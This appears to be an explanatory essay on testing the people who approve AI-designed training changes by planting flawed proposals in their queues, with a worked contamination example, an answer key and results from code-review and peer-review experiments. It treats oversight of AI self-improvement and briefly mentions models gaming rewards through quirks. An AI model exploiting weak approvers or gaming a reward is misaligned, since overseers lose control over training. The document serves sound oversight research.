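# Seeded-flaw tests of human approval for AI-designed training changes

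## What a seeded-flaw test is and what approval it would check

A seeded-flaw test measures how well a person who approves proposals rejects bad ones. Testers write deliberately flawed proposals, put them into the approver's ordinary queue, and count how many the approver rejects. Airports test baggage screeners in roughly this way, and software engineers have planted errors in programs since the 1970s to see how many testing finds. The same method could test a newer kind of approver, the person who must consent before an AI company acts on an AI system's proposed change to the training of an AI model.

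### The decision under test

An AI-designed training change is a change to a model's data, reward, training code, settings or evaluation that an AI system proposed. The reward is the score the model is trained to increase, and the evaluation is the set of tests developers use to check whether training worked. In a typical proposal, the AI might recommend removing a filter from the training data and attach the edited code and a chart from a small trial run in which the change helped. The approver reviews the proposal and approves or rejects it.

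Some of this work already happens on a small scale. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In this exercise, a rewrite is acceptable if it passes the checks. In a real training run, somebody would also have to judge whether code that runs fifty times faster still trains the same model, and whether the checks would detect it if it did not.

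A well-known statement that a person must consent to such changes comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes the second of these dialogues, held in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, whose participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. They agreed on a list of red lines, published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first forbids an AI to replicate or upgrade itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers the creation of new AI systems of similar or greater abilities, so it applies to an AI that helps to train its successor.

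The signatories did not define approval. The condition could require only that an authorised person said yes. It could also require that the person would have said no to a bad proposal, since otherwise the answer did not depend on what the AI proposed and the approval did not restrain it. The rest of the statement favours this stricter reading. It says developers must convincingly demonstrate that they will not cross the red lines, and it names rigorous empirical evaluation as one way to do so. A seeded-flaw test is one such evaluation, but it tests the approver instead of the model.

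People disagree about how many changes should need this approval. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson discusses how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. If a company sends every altered setting to an approver, the queue will be long and mostly dull. Testing that approver would reveal little about an approver at a company that sends only major changes, where the queue would be short and the decisions hard.

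### Why the record of approvals is not enough

Companies already keep records of approval. A signature shows that an authorised person consented, and a log adds when they consented and perhaps how long the file stayed open. Neither shows what the person would have done with a worse proposal, because someone can read every line of a change carefully and still miss what is wrong with it.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether an approver read the proposals. Someone who read all 100 and rejected three would have the same 97% approval rate as someone who read none and rejected three at random to look diligent.

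A little algebra makes the difficulty plain. Let *p* be the share of proposals in the queue that are flawed, *C* the share of flawed proposals that the approver stops, and *F* the share of sound ones that the approver stops. Then

approval rate = 1 − [*p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*]

An approval rate of 97% could come from an approver who stops all 3 flawed proposals in a queue of 100, or equally from one who stops 3 of 30 flawed proposals in a queue of the same size and passes the other 27. It could also come from an approver who reads nothing, for whom *C* and *F* are both 3% whatever the queue contains. The company can observe the approval rate, but it does not know *p*, so it cannot calculate *C*. The defects already in the queue are natural flaws, which nobody planted, and at the time of review nobody knows how many there are or where they are.

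One could wait for natural flaws to do damage and then check who approved them. Anthropic did something close to this with its automated code reviewer, a version of its model Claude that checks each proposed change for bugs before it goes in. A retrospective analysis found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai service. This is useful evidence about the automated reviewer, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about human approvers. The sample contains only bugs that people had already let through, so it can't show what share people stop. It also contains only bugs that caused a noticeable incident, and a bad training change may not cause one. The run may finish with normal-looking scores even though the model has learned something slightly different from what its developers intended.

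Seeding gets round the unknown *p* by adding a small batch of proposals for which the testers know the right answer.

### The steps of a test

The work runs roughly in this order:

1. The testers decide which defects the approver ought to stop, and get agreement that each would justify a rejection.
2. They write the flawed proposals, usually by taking a sound AI-designed change and adding one defect. An example is a new batch of training data that contains the answers to the evaluation, so that scores rise while ability does not. They record what each defect is and where it sits.
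3. They prepare control proposals, which are proposals they know to be sound, similar to the flawed ones in length, style and subject.
4. They choose how many of each to plant, and write down beforehand what will count as a catch.
5. They place both kinds in the normal queue among real proposals. The approver does not know which items they planted, which makes this a blind test.
6. The approver works as usual, with the usual tools and under the usual deadlines.
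7. The testers withdraw any flawed proposal that the approver passes, before anyone runs it.
8. They score the decisions, and the company acts on the result.

If a planted defect reaches a real training run, it becomes a real defect, and the test causes the kind of accident it was meant to guard against. So someone other than the approver has to keep the list of planted defects and have the power to withdraw them before they reach a run.

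The test result is nearly meaningless without the control proposals in step 3, which are easy to leave out because they take effort and contain no seeded flaws.

### Catch rate and false rejection rate

A seeded flaw is a defect that testers deliberately put into a proposal, so they know what it is and where it is. The catch rate is the share of seeded flaws that the approver stops. The false rejection rate is the share of sound proposals that the approver stops. Testers measure it on the control proposals because nobody can be sure which of the real proposals in the queue are sound.

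Suppose two approvers each receive 20 flawed proposals and 20 controls:

| | Flawed proposals rejected | Control proposals rejected | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approver A | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 60% | 10% |
| Approver B | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 60% |

A and B catch the same share of the flawed proposals, but B rejects sound proposals just as often as flawed ones, which is what rejecting at random would achieve. Half of the 40 planted proposals are flawed. A passes 26 proposals, of which 8 (31%) are flawed, so a proposal that A approves is noticeably less likely to be flawed. B passes 16, of which 8 are flawed, so B's approval leaves the likelihood of a flaw unchanged at one half.

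Psychologists commonly describe this difference using signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s. Applied here, the theory assumes that each proposal arouses some degree of suspicion in the approver. Flawed proposals arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. Two quantities then describe the approver. Sensitivity is how far apart the two groups are, and so how well the approver can tell flawed proposals from sound ones. The threshold is the level of suspicion above which the approver rejects a proposal.

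If suspicion follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread in both groups, the two rates are enough to calculate both quantities:

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(10%) is about −1.28. Approver A therefore has a sensitivity of 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53, and a threshold of about 0.51. A positive threshold means the approver leans towards approval. Approver B has a sensitivity of 0 and a threshold of about −0.25, so B leans slightly towards rejection.

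The distinction matters because reviewers can easily change their threshold but not their sensitivity. If A's manager asks for more strictness, A can start rejecting anything mildly odd. On the same model, with sensitivity unchanged, this could raise A's catch rate from 60% to 90%, but A would reject 40% of sound proposals and be no better at detecting flaws than before.

Approvers are usually under pressure to approve, since somebody is waiting for every proposal. An approver with A's sensitivity who approves 97 of every 100 sound proposals would stop only about 36% of the flawed ones, despite reading the proposals and being skilled at judging them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that an approver is idle, but it does limit how much even a competent approver can catch, unless the flaws are easy to see.

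All of this applies only to the particular flaws the testers planted. For example, a reviewer can have high sensitivity to a mislabelled data file but never notice a badly chosen reward.

### Where the method comes from

Harlan Mills, a mathematician at IBM, proposed error seeding for software in the early 1970s. Engineers put known errors into a program, let a test team look for errors of any kind, and use the share of planted errors that the team finds to estimate how many unplanted ones remain. Airport security later used planted threats to test screeners. Software projects the image of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag and records whether the screener stops the bag. A test of approvers is closer to the airport version because it mainly measures how well someone performs. Using it to estimate how many natural flaws got through would also require assuming that natural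 flaws are about as hard to find as planted ones.

### How much there is to approve in late 2026

The volume of AI-written work is growing quickly at the large AI companies. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. But quantity is still a problem for the people who approve the code, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if they cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in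 October 2024, and that human developers then review it.

A codebase contains much besides training code, so these percentages are only a loose guide to how many training changes AI designs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is more directly relevant. It reports that the company found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and that humans remained involved even as AI took over some components. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives the internal statistics. As of September, AI did 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code were fully autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The other 88.1% needed a person to set the direction, correct the work or rewrite parts of it.

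That 88.1% measures how often a person took part. A person can give an AI five rounds of instructions and miss the same defect in all five, so the figure should be only a limited comfort to people who worry about control.

AI's role in AI development may also be growing. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that on 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The term here covers AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors. The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February to roughly $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduced.

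An Anthropic experiment from April suggests what may be left for people to do. Agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and an approver who saw only the 97% would have thought the proposal looked excellent and had no warning of this problem.

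### The calls to limit self-improvement

Political pressure grew over the same months. Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that on 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research". According to Fortune (2026), they wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

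Demands became firmer in September. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines before the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). A week later, he wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). On 28 September, after a group of heads of state had jointly called for control of frontier models, Brakel took up Türk's demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), arguing that countries should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel also welcomed an offer from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to let on-site inspectors test the safety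 of their companies' systems.

In the United States, Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill that would go further. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory would report to the agency. Under such a law, a public official would make at least some of the approval decisions, and the official's approval would be no easier to interpret than an employee's.

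Brakel's inspectors would test AI systems, and the powers Stan lists for the new agency include licences, audits and standards for "testing and human control". A seeded-flaw test could fit under those standards, and auditors who already work inside a laboratory would be well placed to plant the flawed proposals. Neither text provides for such a test, nor do the Beijing red lines. A laboratory may test its own approvers this way without publishing that it does.

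## Writing the flawed proposals

The testers have to write proposals that deserve rejection for exactly one reason, which they know in advance. If the planted flaw is harmless, the approver is right to pass the proposal, but the testers will record a miss. If the proposal also contains a flaw that the testers overlooked, the approver may reject it for that reason, and the testers won't learn whether the approver would have caught the planted one. And if nothing in the approver's files could reveal the planted flaw, the testers can't judge the approver by a low catch rate.

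Testers can get a flawed proposal in four ways: by replaying a real defect, altering a sound proposal in one place, asking an expert to write a flawed one, or having a model generate one.

### Replaying a real defect

The most realistic flaw is one that has already happened. A company looks for training changes that somebody approved and later had to undo, restores each proposal to the form the approver first saw, and submits it to an approver who doesn't know its history.

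Most candidates are unusable. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) searched the histories of five open-source Java programs and found 1,179 changes that looked like bug fixes. Only 836 of these had old and new versions that still compiled. A test could reproduce the bug in 437 cases, and the researchers could separate the fix from unrelated edits in 357. They then put each bug back into the repaired program, so that the two versions differed only by the bug. Someone testing approvers can do the same by starting from the repaired proposal and restoring only the defect.

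Training faults are even harder to replay. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites an earlier finding that only 3.48% of GitHub issues about deep-learning faults were reproducible. Even in curated collections, another team could reproduce only 52% of the faults. Replay also favours defects that somebody eventually noticed.

An audit can find natural flaws before they cause an incident. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a program that gives a language model every part of a benchmark task (the instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software environment) and asks it to find contradictions. They ran it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed in several rounds. BenchGuard found 12 defects,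 and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the reference solution read a different data file from the one named in the instructions. In another, the scoring script looked for drug names although the instructions asked for chemical codes.

One of the 12 was contamination with test data, and only one of the five models that Tu and colleagues tried found it. Nobody knows how many defects all five missed. But the audit cost only about $23 for all five models on the 102 tasks, and a company could run a similar one on its own evaluations to collect natural flaws. These would mainly suit proposals that change an evaluation.

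### Altering a sound proposal

Altering a sound proposal takes much less work, because the same kind of alteration works on many proposals. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, took six real applications to a British research council and devised 42 alterations, affecting funding, timeline, competency, fit with the funding call, clarity and impact. For example, they cut budgets, replaced key staff and deleted the explanations of acronyms. The reviewers were AI systems, not people, and they detected 21.2% of the alterations.

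The tester has both versions and so knows exactly what changed, but can be less certain that the original was sound. Of the six applications, two had won funding, one had failed and three were awaiting a decision, so some may already have had serious weaknesses. The alterations also vary in realism. Thorne and colleagues say some of theirs resemble plausible errors, such as an inflated budget, while others, such as substituted acronyms, work more as stress tests.

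Altering a training change can also make its evidence inconsistent with its code. If a tester edits the training code but keeps the old results chart, the chart shows results that the edited code didn't produce. An approver could notice this mismatch without understanding the defect. The testers should therefore rerun the small trial with the altered code and attach the results, whatever they are.

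### Flaws written by experts and by models

Some flaws need an author who understands the subject. For *FindTheFlaws*, a group of five datasets, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to produce faulty solutions to graduate-level science questions. A GPT-4 model wrote the first drafts. The 20 specialists, 17 of whom had PhDs, changed 165 of the 198 drafts and accepted the other 33. Each solution had to contain a clear "first error", a step that other specialists would also identify as the place where the reasoning goes wrong. This rule is useful for training proposals too, because one wrong decision about data can distort every number after it.

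For programming problems, Recchia and colleagues kept a planted bug only if it made the program fail a test case. For mathematics, they started with 187 worked solutions, reviewed the model's corrupted versions by hand and kept 95. In four of these, the faulty reasoning still reached the right answer, so a tester who checked only the final answer would miss the error.

Experts also disagree about what is wrong. In another of the datasets, two medical reviewers read 2,383 sentences of model-written argument about surgery. For 479 sentences, about a fifth, only one reviewer objected. A flaw that one expert considers obvious may therefore be a matter of opinion, so a second expert needs to agree before missing it can count against an approver.

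A model can write flaws in bulk, so the work shifts from writing them to filtering them. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, started with 623 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. They chose peer-reviewed papers to reduce the chance that a reader would find a genuine mistake instead of the planted one. A model listed each paper's main claims and, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. It also recorded the original text and explained the error. A fresh copy of the model then discarded edits that openly pointed out a mistake or only repeated a limitation already stated in the paper.

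The same model then discarded errors that it judged too easy, and any that it could locate when told that the paper contained one. GPT 5 wrote 9,154 errors, of which 468 (5%) passed every step, including the final conversion of the edited paper back into a readable PDF. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,025, of which 1,287 (32%) passed. Human researchers then checked a sample of 58 errors and judged 57 valid. They rejected the other because a reader could not have identified it from the paper alone.

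That is a good result for automatic writing, but a company planting only 20 flaws can afford to have people check every one.

| Source | Main cost | Realism | How to confirm that the flaw is real and the only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed defect | Searching records and isolating the defect | High, but limited to defects somebody noticed | Restore it to the repaired proposal and reproduce the known failure |
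| Altered sound proposal | Low, apart from rerunning the trial | Depends on the alteration | Run both versions, and have a second person look for other faults in the original |
| Written by an expert | Specialists' time, for writing and checking | High if the expert knows how such projects fail | Ask another expert to find the first error and any others |
| Generated by a model | Little for writing, much for filtering | Depends on the model and the filter | Have people check both the error and the source proposal |

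BenchGuard's instructions to its models include two rules that help check that a proposal has only one flaw. The one-fix test treats two complaints as the same defect if a single repair would remove both. The split test treats them as separate defects if someone could repair one without the other. Testers can apply both rules by repairing the planted flaw and asking whether a careful reader would still reject the proposal. If so, it contains another flaw.

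### Whether artificial faults behave like real ones

Software researchers have studied for decades whether artificial faults resemble real ones, mostly using mutants, which are copies of a program, each with one small automatic edit, such as a deleted statement or a plus sign changed to a minus. Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. The evidence was thin, however. Just and colleagues point out that only one of the eight programs studied contained real faults, and that a later replication with a different tool found only a weak correlation.

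Their own study used the 357 real bugs and 230,000 mutants. They counted a bug as coupled to a mutant if a test that exposes the bug also exposes that mutant, which the earlier tests had missed. They found that 73% of the bugs were coupled to at least one mutant. Better editing rules could have covered about another 10%, but the remaining 17% resembled no simple edit. Most of those came from a wrong algorithm, which the developers had to modify or rewrite.

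A tester can turn a sound training proposal into a careless one by changing a line, but it's much harder to give it a mistaken central idea. Proposals with that kind of flaw have to come from experts or from the company's own history.

In deep learning, a fault can enter before or after training. Ahmed and colleagues planted faults in the data or training script before a full training run, and compared them with faults planted directly in a trained model. The faults planted before training were the closest match for 56 of 86 real bugs. They measured the match by the probability that a test input that exposes the planted fault also exposes the real one. For most kinds of fault planted before training, the median probability was above 0.5, and for the best kind it was about 0.6. The match was weaker for faults in data than for faults in programs.

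So testers have good reason to train a small model on the flawed version instead of making up its results. But with a probability of 0.6, planted and natural flaws could still differ considerably. All these studies also measure what automated tests detect, and only a trial with people can show whether someone reading a proposal finds different flaws hard to detect.

### Ordinary flaws in training changes

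The flaws below are mistakes that a competent team might make in a hurry, and several resemble documented errors. Among the bugs that Ahmed and colleagues collected, 20 involved training data quality and 12 involved missing preprocessing, the preparation that data needs before training. BenchGuard's findings included mismatched scoring rules and, in a second benchmark, a reference program that dropped two samples with no notice.

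| Flaw | Example in a proposal | What an approver could check |
|---|---|---|
| Test data left in the training set | New web pages include benchmark problems with their answers | Search the training set for test problems |
| Reward that pays for the wrong thing | A reward meant for helpful answers rises with length | Read some of the highest-scoring answers |
| Unfair baseline | The new method had 40 rounds of tuning and the old one had none | Compare the effort and computing spent on each |
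| Claimed gain within noise | A rise of 0.4 points on a 500-problem test, from one run | Ask for repeat runs; each score is uncertain by about 2 points |
| Wrong labels | A conversion script swaps two categories | Read a random sample of labelled items |
| Missing preprocessing | The new data skips a cleaning step that the old data went through | Compare the two preparation scripts |
| Settings chosen on the test set | The proposal reports the best of 30 versions, picked by test score | Ask which data guided the choice |
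| Evaluation that measures something else | The scoring script rejects correct answers in a different format | Score a few answers by hand |
| Unexplained exclusions | The analysis leaves out two failed runs | Count the runs started and the runs reported |

The mix of planted flaws should match the mix of changes the company makes. If most of its proposals alter rewards, most of the planted flaws should be in rewards.

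### Severity and difficulty

Severity is how much harm a flaw would do if the approver let it through. Difficulty is how hard the flaw is to find. Testers should grade them separately, since a flaw's severity doesn't determine its difficulty.

Tu and colleagues grade benchmark defects as critical, high, medium or low, according to how far they corrupt the result. Adapted to training changes, the scale might look like this:

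- Critical: the change would ruin the run or the model.
- High: the main evidence for the change is false, or the model would learn something its developers don't want.
- Medium: the proposal overstates its case, but a fully informed approver would still accept it.
- Low: the error has no practical effect.

The main catch rate should count only critical and high flaws. A sensible approver may let a low flaw through with a comment, and counting that as a miss would penalize approvers for good judgement. The testers should grade the flaws before anyone sees the results, ideally with someone who has the authority to say what the company would reject.

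Testers need to measure how hard each flaw is to find, because writers are bad at judging how visible their own mistakes are. They can give each proposal to several qualified people other than the approvers being tested, with the same files and the same amount of time, and record how many find the flaw. Ten readers are enough to sort flaws roughly into easy, medium and hard.

A language model can judge more quickly how hard a flaw is to spot, but it may miss different flaws than people do. The AI reviewers that Thorne and colleagues tested detected only about 6% of the clarity alterations and none of the changes to acronyms, yet unclear writing is one of the most common complaints from human grant reviewers.

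Suppose an approver catches 95% of easy flaws and 20% of hard ones. On average, they would catch 80% of the flaws in a test with 16 easy and 4 hard, but 35% in a test with 4 easy and 16 hard. If the natural flaws that reach this approver are mostly hard, because automatic checks have already removed the easy ones, then the 80% figure badly overstates the share they would catch in practice.

Software testers have also found that planted faults can be too easy to catch. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) used several programs from a standard repository that come with artificial faults. Test suites caught 60% of those faults on average, which the researchers took as a sign that the faults were too trivial to challenge a test suite. They replaced them with mutants from an earlier study, and removed duplicates and edits that didn't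 change the program's behavior. Duplicates are also a problem in a test of approvers, because several copies of one flaw mostly measure the same skill.

Planting only hard flaws misleads in the opposite direction. Xi and colleagues discarded most of their errors because a model found them or judged them too easy, which makes sense for a benchmark meant to challenge AI systems. A company that filtered its flaws this way would get a low catch rate partly because it had removed the easy ones. It's better to plant flaws of varying difficulty and report the catch rate for each level separately.

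### A worked example

The following proposal is invented. An AI system suggests a new filter for the mathematical web pages used in training:

> This change would replace the current filter with one that keeps pages containing a full worked solution. The trial compared two small models, one with each filter, trained on the same amount of text with the same settings, with three runs each. The average score on a 4,000-problem mathematics benchmark rose from 61% to 70%, and all three runs agreed to within one point. The code, settings file, list of data sources, and results by problem group are attached.

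The gain is far larger than the noise, the comparison is fair, and the filter does what the proposal describes. The planted flaw is an overlap between the training and test problems. The benchmark grew by 1,000 problems in June, but the step that removes test problems from the training data still uses a list from March, so many of the June problems are in the training set with their solutions.

An attentive approver could find this in several ways. The settings file gives the date of the removal list, and the results file gives the date of the benchmark. The list of sources includes a public archive of contest problems, which is also where the June problems came from. The clearest evidence is in the results by group, shown here with a last column that only the testers have:

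| Problems | Current filter | New filter, as proposed | New filter, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 older problems | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| 1,000 added in June | 58% | 82% | 62% |
| All 4,000 | 61% | 70% | 65% |

The new filter improves the score by 4 points on the older problems and by 24 on the June ones. This gap should make an approver ask whether the training data overlaps with the June problems, though it doesn't prove that, because a better filter might help more with some problems than others. Searching the training data for a few of the June problems would then show whether there is an overlap.

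The testers' answer key might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defect | Training data includes June test problems and their solutions |
| First error | The line in the settings file that selects the March removal list |
| Proof that it is real | A text search finds 900 of the 1,000 June problems; with the June list it finds none, and the score falls to 65% |
| Severity | High |
| Difficulty | Medium: 5 of 10 trial readers found it within an hour |
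| Counts as a catch | The approver stops the proposal and names the overlap, the outdated list or the suspicious June scores |
| Record separately | The approver stops the proposal for an unrelated reason |
| Repair | Use the June list and repeat the trial |
| Control version | The same proposal with the June list and the 65% result |

The flaw belongs in the main catch rate because the right decision is to send the proposal back for a simple repair. Approving this version would teach the model the answers to nearly a quarter of the benchmark, and the company could no longer use those problems to judge that model. Somebody could object to the severity grade, since the filter does help and a fully informed approver would want it, but that approver would ask for the repair first.

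The control version should go to a different approver, because anyone who saw both would notice the difference. Before either goes out, two people who had no part in writing them should read the control and look for any reason to reject it. If they find one, the testers have to fix it in both versions and run the trial again.

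## What reviewers of code and research papers catch

Researchers have planted flaws in code and research papers and counted how many reviewers noticed them. Of the tasks tested this way, reviewing code and reviewing papers are the closest to approving a training change. On average, reviewers for a medical journal found about 30% of the major errors planted in a paper. Results for code vary much more. In two experiments on security flaws, the share of reviewers who found a given flaw ranged from 3% to 68%, depending on the flaw and on whether anyone had asked them to look for security problems.

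### Security flaws in code

In an experiment published in 1987, Victor Basili and Richard Selby gave small programs with known faults to 32 professional programmers and 42 students. The professionals found more faults by reading the code than by running tests on it.

Code review is now usually quicker and less formal. A developer reads the edited lines on a screen, writes comments and decides whether to accept the change. In *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues reproduced this process online with 146 volunteers, most of them software developers. Each reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. The researchers told them only that the study was about code review, without mentioning security.

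Eighty of the volunteers received code that allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data. The other 66 received code that let an employee buy a negative number of holiday days and so collect money instead of paying it. Of the 80, 52 (65%) found the SQL injection flaw, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the negative-number flaw.

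Both flaws occur because the program trusts whatever the user types, and a programmer can fix either with a simple check. But textbooks describe SQL injection, whereas a reviewer had to imagine somebody buying minus five days of holiday. Similarly, someone approving a training change might catch a textbook mistake, such as test problems left in the training data, but miss one that textbooks don't cover, such as a reward that the model can raise through some quirk of one company's product.

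The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug in both versions, and about half of each group found it, so lack of effort doesn't explain the difference.

After the first review, the researchers told the volunteers that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let them reread the code. Of the 80 who had missed the vulnerability, 60 still didn't find it. Most of the misses therefore weren't lapses of attention that a general warning could correct.

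### Errors in medical papers

Peer review is closer to the other half of an approver's job, judging whether a trial supports the claims made for it. In a 1998 experiment, William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious drug-trial report containing 10 major errors and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. Of the 199 who made a recommendation, 15 recommended accepting the paper and 67 recommended revisions. About two-thirds of the reviewers missed that the results didn't support the conclusions.

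Researchers at the BMJ, a general medical journal, ran a similar test at about the same time. They put eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The median reviewer spotted two errors. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none.

A later, larger BMJ trial followed the same reviewers over time. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers about ways of organising clinical work. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that the reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine. These averages may be slightly high, because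 the reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed.

Reviewers also differed a lot. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of finding each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4. So a company can't assume its approver is close to the average.

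These papers were so bad that reviewers should have recommended rejection. Of the reviewers who had received no training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had found only 24% of its major errors. This is possible because a reviewer needs only one serious error to reject a paper. A reviewer with an independent 30% chance of finding each of nine errors would find at least one 96% of the time.

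A seeded training proposal normally contains one flaw, so the approver has only one chance to catch something. The 30% figure is therefore a better guide to how approvers will perform than the 76%, though it may be too low. Schroter and colleagues note that some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. An approver who has found nothing wrong has no such reason to stop.

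Noticing an error didn't always lead to rejection either. Reviewers most often found biased randomization, a faulty way of deciding which patients get which treatment. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had identified it. Among those who didn't reject, the share was below 40% for every paper, so a good many may still have seen the bias and asked only for revisions. The code experiments have a similar gap, because the researchers counted a flaw as found if a reviewer's comments identified it, and a developer can write such a comment and still approve the change.

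### Instructions, checklists and training

Telling people what kind of problem to look for had the largest effect in any of these experiments. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) asked 150 people, again mostly software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that register users for a web service. The code had two security flaws. It wrote the user's private data, including the password, to a log file if a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, a method security experts have long considered broken.

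| What the reviewers received | Found the private data in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| A request to look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The request and a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The request and a 7-item checklist fitted to this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Averaged over both flaws, the share of reviewers who found them was 12% without the request and 54% with it, about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues describe reviewers who received the request as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

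Adding a checklist to the request made no significant difference. Both checklists included questions about the two planted flaws, and the researchers asked reviewers to work through every item. More than half of the reviewers with a checklist still missed the private data in the log. A checklist can remind an approver to ask whether the training data overlaps with the test, but the approver still has to find the answer.

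Earlier experiments on checklists had mixed results. Braz and colleagues mention one with undergraduates in which a checklist helped reviewers find more problems and halved the false alarms. Three others found no significant benefit, including work by Adam Porter and colleagues in the 1990s on documents that specify what a program should do. For research papers, Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, concluded from two studies of 421 manuscripts that emailing peer reviewers reminders about checklist items probably has little or no effect on how completely papers report their methods and results.

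A specific question can also help an AI reviewer. In pilot work for *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) found that GPT-4 gave more useful answers when asked to look for errors than when asked to write a review. They then planted one error in each of 13 short computer science papers, and GPT-4 found seven. Current models are far stronger, so that score is now mainly of historical interest.

Anyone running a seeded-flaw test should therefore give approvers the same instructions they normally receive. If the testers say they are looking for contaminated data, they will measure how well people find contamination after a hint. A company that prefers the catch rate with the hint can add it to the normal instructions, but should check whether approvers still catch other flaws. In the holiday experiment, nobody reported the ordinary bug for the first time while rereading the code for a vulnerability.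 This is only weak evidence that a narrow request distracts people, because they had already read the code once and rereading was optional.

Training had less effect than a simple request. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a one-day workshop, a home-study package, or no training. The table gives each group's results on the next two papers it reviewed.

| Group | Major errors found, 2–3 months after training | Recommended rejection | Major errors found, about 6 months later |
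|---|---|---|---|
| Home study | 3.14 of 9 | 92% | 3.37 of 9 |
| Workshop | 2.96 of 9 | 84% | 3.18 of 9 |
| No training | 2.13 of 9 | 76% | 2.71 of 9 |

At first, trained reviewers found about one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did. By the third paper, the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for how well reviewers had done before training. But 91% of the home-study group still chose to reject, compared with 74% of the untrained group.

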